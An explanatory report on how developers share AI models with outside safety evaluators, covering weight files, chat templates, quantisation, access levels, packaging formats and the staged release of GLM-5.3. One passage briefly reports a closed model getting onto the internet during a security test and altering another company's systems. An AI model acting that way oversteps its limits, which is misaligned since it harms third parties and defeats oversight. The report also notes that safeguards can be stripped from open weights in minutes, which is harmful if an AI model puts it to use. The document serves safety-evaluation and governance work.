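# Sharing AI models with outside safety evaluators: repositories, packaging formats and protected testing

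## What an evaluator needs in order to run a model

A third-party evaluator tests an AI model that another organisation, the developer, trained. The evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, records the output, and judges whether the model could help somebody do serious harm or whether users can get round its safeguards. Third-party evaluators include private groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

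Testing can't start until the model is running somewhere. Running a large model requires several compatible files, a program to read them and a machine with enough memory to hold them. The evaluator either obtains all of these or relies on the developer to run the model, depending largely on what each side wants to protect.

### What each side protects

A developer's most valuable secret is usually the weights, the numbers learned in training, which together with the network's architecture determine what a model does. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who copies the weight files gets the trained model without paying for it. Developers also hold back architecture, training methods, training data and the details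 of their safeguards, since a person who knows how a filter works can defeat it more easily. The paper adds the exact version of the model to this list, since a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another.

Evaluators protect their test prompts because, if the prompts end up in later training data, a model can score well simply because it was trained on the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Evaluators also have a safety reason to protect prompts about cyberattacks or weapons, since the prompts themselves may be dangerous.

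Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define the conflict between the model's owner and the evaluator. P_M is what the owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem, and if P_E and R_M also overlap, the problem is mutual. This problem already affects which tests people run. The ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark has a "semi-private" set of questions and a fully held-out set, and the testers gave OpenAI's o3 model only the semi-private set because they could reach o3 only through an interface that OpenAI ran.

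### The parts of a runnable model

The files for GLM-5.3, a large model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, are an example of what a developer has to give an evaluator. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a website that stores model files. Z.ai's repository for *GLM-5.3* (2026) holds 141 weight files, an index that maps each block of weights to its file, two configuration files, two tokenizer files and a chat template. Together they take up about 756 gigabytes.

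A missing weight file does little harm, because the model normally fails to load and the tester notices. Altered weights are worse because the model still loads and answers fluently, so the tester may not notice that its behaviour has changed.

The main configuration file describes the structure of the network. For GLM-5.3, it names the architecture and specifies, among many other things, that eight "experts" (sub-networks) process each token. If that number were changed, the same weights would carry out a different calculation.

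The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The weights adapt to that numbering during training, so a model produces nonsense when run with a tokenizer from another model family. A nearly right tokenizer is more troublesome because it may damage only rare words or special markers, which makes the errors harder to notice.

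Inference code is the program that does the model's arithmetic. Z.ai's repository contains none, so the tester's serving engine (the program that loads weights and generates output) must already include code for the architecture named in the configuration file. Code for a new architecture can contain errors for a while. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025), a guide written for OpenAI, explains how to check whether one's own set-up, or a hosting company's, runs the gpt-oss models properly, and says that getting them to perform as expected might take some time. Developers of proprietary models generally keep their inference code as secret as their weights.

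### Chat templates

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, even when it is used for chat. The chat template turns a conversation into that sequence and adds markers to show who wrote what and where the model's answer should begin. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses a pair of instruction markers around the user's words, and the other uses a marker for the speaker's role. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the tester leaves out the last marker, which opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

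A tester would probably spot that. Other template errors leave no trace in the transcript, and Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, an introductory article with almost the same title, calls the result "severe, silent performance degradation". Raschka's *Why prompt templates matter* describes one cause, in which one program formats the conversation and a second adds another start-of-text marker. The model's behaviour can then change although the printed prompt looks almost identical. In a test for dangerous abilities, an error like this is easy to miss because it produces a low score, which is a welcome result.

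Templates also carry settings. GLM-5.3's template writes a line about reasoning effort into every conversation, and Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists three permitted levels: low, high and max. Any other value becomes max, so a tester who typed "medium" would get max without an error message. The template also keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation unless the user turns this off, which Z.ai advises doing for ordinary chat. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss to remove earlier reasoning. A test harness, the program that sends prompts and scores answers, will therefore mishandle one of these models if it treats them alike. *Chat templates*, from the documentation for the harness lm-evaluation-harness, describes the template as an option the tester turns on, with a separate option for adding general instructions (a system prompt) at the start.

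The chat template matters especially for safety results. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that in chat models from many developers, the internal signals that separate harmful requests from harmless ones are especially clear at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which the template supplies. A model tested without those tokens will probably refuse less reliably, though this is an inference from internal signals, not a measurement of refusals.

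### Quantisation

Quantisation means storing weights in fewer bits to save memory. For example, the four weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.04 and −0.56 need 64 bits when stored at 16 bits each. Dividing them by a shared scale of 0.1 and rounding to the nearest whole number gives 7, −3, 0 and −6, which fit in 4 bits each. Multiplying back gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.00 and −0.60, so three of the four weights have changed, and 0.04 has become zero. If the network simply added the four together, the result would change from −0.13 to −0.20. A large model contains billions of such errors. Most of them roughly cancel, but a few can change which word the model produces next, including whether it starts an answer or a refusal.

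People accept this because of the space it saves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters (individual weights) for the larger model, which would fill about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits each, including a quarter-bit for the shared scales. This shrank the file to about 65 gigabytes, small enough for a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It stored about 751 billion of the 753 billion parameters in 8 bits each and kept some sensitive parts, such as the routers that pick the experts, at higher precision.

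OpenAI did the last stage of gpt-oss training with the quantisation already in place, so the released file is the model that OpenAI trained and tested. Copies that other people compress afterwards may not match the model the developer tested. Hugging Face lists 37 quantised versions of GLM-5.3, so a report that an evaluator tested GLM-5.3 is incomplete unless it names the version.

### The model and the system around it

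Hurel and colleagues define a model as the trained network, with its architecture and weights, and a system as what people use, which is the model plus an interface, data connections, safety filters and a setting. OpenAI made the same distinction when it called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card. It explained that other people would build the systems, and that some would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products.

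Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the weights. They are included in the model file, although a determined user can train them out. System-level safeguards are the filters, classifiers and instructions that the developer runs around the model, and they are not included when someone downloads the weights.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, while Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted users with some of the biology and cybersecurity safeguards relaxed. If an evaluator asks Fable 5.1 for help with a dangerous pathogen, small separate AI systems check the exchange, and when one of them detects a forbidden biology task, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. The evaluator then records a harmless answer that the model under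 test did not write. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes this mechanism for Fable 5, and Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. If the evaluator sends the same request to Mythos 5.1 with the biology safeguards relaxed, it reaches the shared weights, and the model's trained refusals are almost the only protection left. Anthropic judges that those weights could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon.

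Even a system prompt can change a model's test results. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved its results. The card leaves it a little unclear what safeguards Mythos 5.1 has, because Anthropic describes them as "more permissive" in one place and writes in another that Mythos has none. An evaluator would need to know which safeguards, if any, applied during the test.

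Which set-up to test depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know what the public can extract today should test the system, while one who wants to know what a thief with the weights could do should test the weights, and preferably also a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, Z.ai reports 84.5 for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The first score is for a set of weights, but the second is for a system that may have passed some of the questions to a weaker model, and readers can't tell from the score alone how many.

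### Open weights, closed weights and levels of access

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3 or gpt-oss, whatever its licence permits them to do afterwards. The developer of a closed-weight, or proprietary, model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an interface. A developer cannot undo the release of weights. OpenAI notes that once gpt-oss is released, it can neither add protections nor revoke access.

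How much of a model an evaluator can see is a separate question from where the weights are held. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token, and may let the evaluator train the model further on chosen examples. White-box access gives the evaluator a complete view of the model's internal activity and its gradients (the signals that show how a change in each weight would change the output), and lets the evaluator retrain the model towards any goal.

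Researchers define these access levels differently. Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat such information as a separate question. Downloading an open-weight model therefore gives white-box access under the narrower definition but usually not under the wider one, because few developers publish their training data. Access also varies within a level. Black-box access to a helpful-only model with the filters switched off can reveal far more about dangerous abilities than black-box access to the public product. A developer can also offer some grey-box and white-box tools through its own interface, which lets the evaluator examine the model's internals without the weights leaving the developer's systems.

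### Five routes to a running model

Google DeepMind (2026) describes the traditional choice as a trade-off in which either the evaluator hands over the prompts or the developer hands over the weights. The table shows what each party ends up with. A container (second row) is a software bundle that includes a program and everything it needs to run. A secure enclave (last row) is hardware that encrypts a running program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The entries in that row follow the design of Trask and colleagues.

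| Route | Who holds the weights | Who holds the test prompts | Who controls the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from a public repository | The evaluator, like anyone else who downloads them | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| Packaged container | The evaluator, inside the container | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| Developer-run endpoint (a network address that accepts prompts) | The developer | The evaluator, but the developer receives them in plain text | The developer |
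| On-site access | The developer | The evaluator, who brings them to the developer's machines | The developer |
| Secure enclave | The developer, with a protected copy in the enclave | The evaluator, with a protected copy in the enclave | Whichever party launches the enclave, with no special power except to switch it off |

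## How model repositories supply models for testing

A public repository involves less negotiation than any other way of sharing a model. The developer uploads the files once, and anyone with enough hardware can then test the model without signing a contract or telling the developer. Hugging Face is the best-known such site, and Alibaba runs a similar one in China called ModelScope.

### The files and their size

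Z.ai's repository for *GLM-5.3* contains 155 files. Besides the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template, it has a licence, a README file that Hugging Face displays as the model card, a file of default settings for generating text, and five small files of test results. The files total 756 gigabytes, which limits who can test the model, because holding the weights alone takes ten 80-gigabyte graphics processors. The German site KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for *GLM-5.3*. At that size, each of the 753 billion parameters has about 2.3 bits, so the copy being tested is heavily quantised.

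In its article on *GLM-5.3*, the Italian technology firm noze lists a second official repository that stores each weight in 16 bits. That version would take up about 1.5 terabytes.

### Version history and the commit hash

Hugging Face keeps the files under Git, a version-control system. Each time the owner saves a change, Git records a "commit" and gives it a hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from the contents of the files and the history before them, so changing one character in a file produces a different hash. Z.ai last changed the *GLM-5.3* repository on 4 September 2026, a week after it published the weights, and the current hash begins with aca966e. A tester who requests GLM-5.3 by name gets the newest files, but can add a hash to get the files as they stood at that commit.

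Some of the changes that outsiders have proposed to Z.ai are trivial, such as one that corrects a typo in the README. Another alters the chat template so that it works in llama.cpp, a program for running models on smaller machines. If Z.ai accepted this change, later testers could send the model differently formatted text even though the weights were the same. Readers can check for this if the test report gives the hash.

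Interfaces usually offer no equivalent. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its subscription service, it automatically rerouted requests for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.1 to the new model, according to DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone partway through testing GLM-5.2 on that service would have finished the test on a different model.

### The model card and the serving commands

The developer writes the model card, so its scores are the developer's own claims. The footnotes are often more useful to an evaluator than the scores. For example, Z.ai's card for *GLM-5.3* records that the model attempted 1,507 CyberGym tasks once each, at maximum reasoning effort, using a particular version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Z.ai removed the version history from the code under test and blocked most of the internet to stop the model from looking up answers.

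Other footnotes also affect how to read the table. Z.ai reports "2h" and "6h" results on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It adjusted these times for how fast each model generates text, so they aren't clock hours. As noze's article on *GLM-5.3* points out, this amounts to giving the models equal numbers of tokens. Z.ai also removed some anti-cheating checks from PostTrainBench and SWE-Marathon because the checks rejected valid work, and had a language model inspect the solutions instead. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the standard version of either benchmark will therefore run a slightly different test from Z.ai's.

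The page also suggests commands for starting the model. With the serving engine vLLM, a single command containing the repository's name downloads the files, loads them and opens an endpoint on the tester's own machine. The command includes no commit hash, so it fetches the newest version. The sample requests also need changing before an evaluation. In vLLM's instructions for *GLM-5.3*, one example sets reasoning effort to "high" and limits the answer to 4,096 tokens, and another limits it to 256. Z.ai advises keeping the effort at "max" to reproduce its scores, and it allowed up to 163,840 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The short limits are fine for checking that the server replies, but in an evaluation they would probably cut off many answers and lead the tester to underestimate the model.

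### What the licence allows

GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which, according to noze's article on *GLM-5.3*, follows the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, almost word for word. Anyone may use, copy, modify, publish and sell the model, and the licence adds explicit rights to run it, fine-tune it and make new models from it. An evaluator can therefore train away the model's refusals to test how it behaves without them, and can publish the results without asking Z.ai. Some commercial software has more restrictive terms. Several database companies, for example, have long forbidden their customers to publish benchmark results without permission.

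Z.ai added the condition that a company selling outsiders access to the model must first pass a security review if the company and its affiliates together have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides the scope of the review. The condition doesn't affect evaluators who run a private copy, but it could affect those who would rather pay a very large cloud company to host the model, since the host might need Z.ai's approval first. It also keeps GLM-5.3 outside the usual definition of open-source software, although news reports often call it open source. Z.ai released a smaller model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, under the plain MIT licence.

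Conditions aimed at big companies are not unusual. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence with an extra term requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Neither developer's condition restricts safety testing.

### Gated and private repositories

The GLM-5.3 repository is public, so anyone can download the files without an account. Anyone can see a gated repository's page, but users must log in and request access before they can download anything. The owner can approve requests automatically or review each one. A private repository is visible only to its owner and the members of the owner's organisation. To download gated or private files, the tester's program must send an access token, a secret string that identifies the tester's account to Hugging Face.

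A developer could use either kind to give a model to chosen testers before release. It would upload the finished files to a private repository, add the testers' accounts, and tell them which commit to download. If the testers found nothing serious, the developer could make the same repository public. The commit hash would stay the same, so the testers could show that they had tested the released files. If the developer retrained the model in response to their findings, the hash would change, and the results would apply only to the older version.

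Sharing a model with testers through Hugging Face has two weaknesses. Hugging Face stores the files, so the developer has to trust another company with its weights. And if the developer later withdraws a tester's access, the tester can't download the model again but still has any copy already on their machine.

There are few documented cases of developers using a gated or private repository in this way. The nearest example connected with GLM-5.3 is a gated Hugging Face page called *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, where visitors must log in and wait for manual approval. Z.ai had invited security organisations to apply for its partner programme through a Google Form, and somebody rebuilt the form as this page. The page demonstrates that the mechanism would work, but no tester is known to have received GLM-5.3 through it.

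Developers have shared weights with limited groups by other means, and some of those weights leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied through a form, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 a quantised copy of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Neither leak came from a safety evaluator, but each additional person with a copy adds to the risk of a leak. A leak would do much less harm to a developer that intends to publish the weights in two weeks than to one that never intends to publish them.

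### Leaderboards that tested models from the hub

Public repositories also let evaluators test models in bulk. From 2023 to March 2025, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models on a fixed set of benchmarks. To enter a model, a user typed its repository name, the commit and the number format into a form. The model had to be public, have a licence and a model card, and load in Hugging Face's standard software without extra code from the uploader, because such code could be malicious. Hugging Face then downloaded the weights, ran the tests on its own machines with lm-evaluation-harness and published the scores.

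Hugging Face tested more than 13,000 models this way for its leaderboard, many of them variants that hobbyists and small companies had made from a few well-known originals. Developers only had to upload the files, and each version of the leaderboard used the same tests for every model. Closed-weight models could not be included because their weights were not available to download. When Hugging Face retired the leaderboard, it said that the benchmarks were becoming obsolete as models changed, and that keeping the ranking might encourage people to improve their models in irrelevant ways.

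Hugging Face now lets people attach test results to a model's own repository, and the five result files in GLM-5.3's repository serve this purpose. Outsiders can propose additions, and have offered scores for GLM-5.3 on several benchmarks, including a set of long tasks on which it solved 12 out of 77. This system can keep up with new benchmarks more easily, but the scores no longer come from a common test procedure. The repository for the older GLM-5 lists two scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs: 72.8 from the benchmark's official evaluation and 77.8 from Z.ai. Different set-ups may explain the gap, but someone comparing GLM-5 with another model has to decide which score to use.

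### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and subscribers to its coding service could use the model immediately. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that Z.ai would release the weights on Hugging Face within two weeks. The cloud company Spheron says programmers could also pay for access by the token from 14 August, but an article on *GLM-5.3* in the Chinese outlet TMTPost gives the date as 19 August. The later date is more likely, since DataNorth noted on 17 August that Z.ai had not yet published a price per token.

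The company attributed the delay to the model's skill at hacking. In the card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls this skill "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected during the last stage of training. But Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The improvement was largest on attacks. With ExploitGym's longer time limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks, up from 39 for GLM-5.2.

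During the two weeks, Z.ai planned to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the model's safeguards. It gave selected security partners access in what Axios describes as controlled environments, which sounds more like a supervised service than a download. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that only these partners could use the most sensitive attack features. The article also quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI governance organisation Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

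Z.ai had worked with outside security teams before. In its report on *GLM-5.3*, the newspaper Yicai says that more than ten teams, including Tsinghua University, the security company Qi'anxin and Tencent's Xuanwu laboratory, had used Z.ai's models to look for vulnerabilities in real software since GLM-5.2. They found 2,436 in 269 projects. This work shows a good deal about what the models can do, but it didn't test whether they would refuse to help a criminal.

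Spheron reports that the weights appeared on 28 August at 15:22 UTC, 38 minutes before the time on the placeholder page. Some accounts give 25 August, probably because Z.ai created the repository that day. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had come out by 27 August. People had already tested it through an interface without knowing whose it was. Its temporary name was Ox Alpha, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), which uses Z.ai's Chinese name, Zhipu.

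According to the Chinese outlet IThome's article on GLM-5.3, Zixuan Li of Z.ai said the company spent the two extra weeks on a comprehensive safety evaluation. The model card contains no results from that evaluation. Some users complained on the repository's discussion page that the model refused more often than GLM-5.2. That would fit with extra safety training, but a few complaints are weak evidence.

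### Whether testing must come before upload

The argument for testing a model before release is that a developer cannot undo an upload. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. By 2 September, five days after the release, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads from the main repository, and compressed copies made by a company called Unsloth had another 74,544, according to noze's article on *GLM-5.3*. One person can account for several downloads, but Z.ai clearly could no longer get the files back.

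MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks governments can do more after an open model is released than people claim. Most users get open models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from companies like Amazon, and a government can order those companies to stop offering a model. GLM-5.3 supports this point, because few people own hardware that can run the full model. A ban would do much less against a well-funded group that had already downloaded the weights and had its own machines. Such groups are one of the main reasons to worry about a model that is good at hacking.

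MacCarthy writes that removing an open-weight model's safeguards sometimes takes only minutes. In his example, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy still wants developers to install safeguards, and notes that people can also strip them from closed models by fine-tuning. But a pre-release test that measures only refusals is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do a week later. The developer also needs to test a helpful-only version and assess how much it adds to what available open models can already do.

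Z.ai's own figures partly show how much GLM-5.3 added to the attack tools already available to the public. On CyberGym, it scored 84.5, against 80.0 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot had launched in July, so the new release added only a little to the public's ability to find flaws. On the longer ExploitGym test, however, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Kimi K3 completed 70. Publishing GLM-5.3 therefore gave anyone who could run it a substantially better attack tool, although the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remained well ahead.

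DataNorth reported that Z.ai had promised to release the weights two weeks after launch, once the evaluation and hardening were complete. Z.ai released them exactly two weeks after launch. Without published results, or an advance statement of what result would have led to a longer delay, outsiders can't know whether the evaluation could have stopped or further delayed the release. The two-week delay did give defenders warning and Z.ai time to change the model, with little apparent downside for the company.

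The case for publishing is also strong. Open weights let businesses adapt a model to their own needs and increase competition, which MacCarthy accepts even as he argues for more testing. They can also help defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face was investigating a security breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this problem by requiring organisations to register before they can use the strongest hacking abilities. Registration keeps out some criminals, but it also lets the company decide which defenders get help. The same article reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement. His concern is reasonable,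 though OpenAI also competes with these models.

Publication also brings in far more evaluators. Z.ai chose the partners who had early access, but anyone could test the model after 28 August. Their findings can warn defenders and correct the developer's claims, but they come too late to keep the weights private. This is a reason to have independent testing before the upload as well, which governments have not always asked for. MacCarthy reported in August 2026 that the US government's voluntary review of new models apparently left out those with open weights. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less carefully just because the public will be able to download it.

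## Packaging formats and the standard interface for testing

The weight files in a repository come in several formats, and a serving engine loads them to run a model that a test harness can query. Some companies bundle the files and the engine into a package with preset settings, which saves work but makes the settings easier to overlook.

### Weight files

Most large open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, come as safetensors files. Hugging Face designed the format to replace pickle, the older default in the programming library PyTorch, because a pickle file can run hidden code when somebody opens it. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* explains that the first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each tensor (a table of numbers) with its name, shape, number format and position. The numbers follow the header. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 weights at 16 bits each takes 2,097,152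 bytes, and a program can read those bytes and skip the rest. This helps when several processors each need a different part of the model. Loading BLOOM, an open model from 2022, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors, against ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files. Hugging Face gave the format to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*.

A safetensors file leaves out the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and inference code. The format also doesn't check the tensor values, so a damaged model can still be a valid file.

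GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, puts nearly everything in one file. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, describes a list of named entries, including the architecture, tokenizer and chat template, followed by the weights, which are often quantised. Newer files can also record the sampling settings, which control how the engine picks each token from the model's probabilities.

The GGUF specification aims to include all the information needed to load a model, but a model can load and still not work properly. *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, by NobodyWho, a developer of software for running models locally, lists several gaps. GGUF has no standard description of how a model writes a tool call (a request to run a program or look something up), so programmers have to write a parser for each model family. Most GGUF files also lack the entry that marks where the model's reasoning ends and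 its answer begins. In a test of an AI agent, a faulty parser could treat a valid tool call as ordinary text, and the tester would blame the model for the failure.

Converting a GGUF file back does not undo the quantisation. Hugging Face's *GGUF* guide explains that its Transformers library expands the weights to 32 bits each when it loads them. The expanded weights take up more memory but still contain the rounding errors.

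An ONNX file stores a model's weights and its calculation, which is written as a graph of standard operations such as multiplying or adding two tables. Any program that supports those operations can run the model. The operations have version numbers, so a later change to the definition of "add" doesn't alter an old model. But ONNX has few operations for text, so the tokenizer and chat template usually have to run separately. The basic file is also limited to two gigabytes. mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* points out that even the small Llama 3.1 8B needs at least 16 gigabytes, so its weights have to go into extra files. ONNX suits smaller models inside finished products, and evaluators of large chat models seldom need it.

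### Serving engines

vLLM and SGLang are the open-source serving engines that developers most often recommend for large open models. The engine spreads the weights across the graphics processors and runs the model once for every token of an answer. It also handles many requests at the same time, which an evaluator with 12,000 prompts needs.

Both engines have defaults that can change a result. By default, vLLM takes its sampling settings from a file in the model's repository, according to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*. A tester who doesn't set the temperature (the randomness in choosing tokens) therefore gets the developer's choice. In SGLang, whoever starts the server can turn reasoning on or off by default, as SGLang's *OpenAI API Completions* explains. Identical requests to the same weights could therefore produce a long chain of reasoning on one server and none on another. Engines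 also differ in their arithmetic, which matters when someone checks a copy against the original.

### Packages that include the engine

NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors that run most large models, packages models as NIM containers. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes a start-up program, a manager that fetches the weights and picks a "profile" to suit the hardware, and the serving engine. Each model-specific container comes with weights and settings that NVIDIA has tested for one model, while a model-free container runs any model the user chooses, including one from a private folder. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 2.1.7 list model-specific containers for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss. GLM-5.3 runs in a model-free container with SGLang.

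Profiles can make the same container run differently on different processors, even though a container should run the same way everywhere. In version 2.1.6, the package for DeepSeek V4 Pro had an 8-bit profile for one NVIDIA processor and a 4-bit profile for another. Two evaluators could therefore start the same container and test differently quantised weights, so a test report needs to identify both the container and the profile.

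The packaged settings can also be wrong. NVIDIA found that two profiles for DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes answered "2" to 2 + 2 when the request didn't set a temperature. Version 2.1.6 of the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash container had reasoning off by default, although an earlier version had it on, and it returned normal-looking answers without any error. The second fault is more worrying for safety testing because a tester looking for dangerous abilities could have tested the model without its reasoning and concluded that it was less capable than it is.

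Not every container includes everything it needs to run. Some profiles for Google's Gemma 4 models download a small helper model from Hugging Face each time they start, so they fail on a machine with no internet connection. Evaluators who isolate their test machines for security would have to switch the helper off or choose another profile.

Cog (2026) is an open-source tool that builds a container from one configuration file. It works for many kinds of model, including image generators. Its containers accept requests in Cog's own format, so a harness written for chat models would need an adapter to use them.

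ModelPack, by contrast, leaves the engine out. The project, hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), specifies how to lay out a model's files in an artefact based on Open Container Initiative (OCI) standards. These standards define how registries store containers. CNCF's *How OCI Artifacts Will Drive Future AI Use Cases* (2025) explains that OCI artefacts use the same registries to store other files.

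*Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) demonstrates the process with a small Qwen model. A command-line tool lists the model's files, packs them into layers, and writes a manifest that gives each layer's size and SHA-256 digest (a hash of its contents). The developer pushes the artefact to a registry, which can check signatures and log every download. The user then attaches the files, read-only, to a container that runs vLLM.

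The digests identify the weights as precisely as a commit hash does on Hugging Face, and an evaluator can replace the engine without changing the model. The format is also gaining support. By August 2026, Docker's tool for running models could write ModelPack files as well as its own format, according to CNCF's *Advancing AI Model Interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026).

Safety evaluators use some of these packages much more than others. In 2025 and 2026, they have usually tested open models using safetensors files with vLLM or a similar engine. NVIDIA includes NIM in its own instructions for safety scans, but there is little public evidence that independent evaluators use it. Cog and ModelPack are used to deploy models, but no published safety evaluation is known to have relied on either.

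### Why the OpenAI-style endpoint became standard

OpenAI opened its chat interface to programmers in March 2023, and many companies wrote software for it. Developers of serving engines copied the interface so that this software would work with their engines too. SGLang's developers describe the aim as "a smooth transition from OpenAI services to self-hosted local models". The example in vLLM's documentation uses OpenAI's Python software, with the address changed to the user's machine. OpenVINO's *OpenAI API chat/completions endpoint* documents the same interface for Intel's model server.

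A request to the standard interface contains the model's name, some settings and a list of messages, each labelled with its writer's role, such as "user". The reply contains the model's message. The server applies the chat template, so the harness doesn't have to add the markers each model uses. This removes one source of error from the harness, but the server's template can still be wrong, and the harness normally has no access to it.

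SGLang's *Basic Usage* also lists an interface modelled on Anthropic's, and vLLM supports OpenAI's newer Responses interface. Some tests need the older "completions" interface, which continues a piece of text without a chat template. NVIDIA's *Industry Benchmarks* requires it for several tests of base models, which have had no chat training.

### One prompt, two endpoints

NVIDIA's safety-testing container can show what happens to a single prompt. Suppose a tester has downloaded an open model and is testing it with a prompt that asks how to break into a neighbour's house.

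1. The harness puts the prompt into a "user" message and adds its settings, which by default include a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 6,144 tokens.
2. It sends the request to the address in its `model_url` setting. Here that is port 8000 on the tester's own machine.
3. vLLM applies the chat template, runs the model and returns the answer as text.
4. The harness sends the prompt and answer to a judge model on port 8001. For the test called Aegis 2.0, the judge is a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters.
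5. The judge labels the answer safe or unsafe. The harness adds the label to its totals and writes the score to a results file.

To test a closed model, the tester changes `model_url`, the only setting that determines where the prompt goes, to the developer's address. The model's name and the access key must match the new address. Steps 1, 4 and 5 stay the same. In step 2 the prompt leaves the tester's machine, and in step 3 the developer's servers process it. The developer may add instructions, screen the prompt, run the model and screen the answer before returning any text.

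The swap sometimes takes extra work. Some OpenAI reasoning models, for instance, have rejected requests that set a temperature, so the tester had to remove that setting. But it is easy enough that evaluators can run the same test on dozens of models, and NVIDIA tells SGLang users that existing software can switch with "little or no change".

### What the shared interface hides

The two replies look alike, but the tester can find out much more about the first.

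| Hidden from the tester | Model on the tester's own engine | Closed model's endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | vLLM can return them for the prompt and the answer | The developer may return none, or only a few; OpenAI's limit is 20 alternatives per token |
| Reasoning | The engine can return all of it, separately from the answer | Often a summary or nothing |
| Exact text the model read | vLLM can return it after applying the template | Usually unavailable |
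| Filters and added instructions | None unless the tester adds them | Present or absent at the developer's choice |
| Changes to the model | None until the tester changes the files | Possible at any time, sometimes under the same name |

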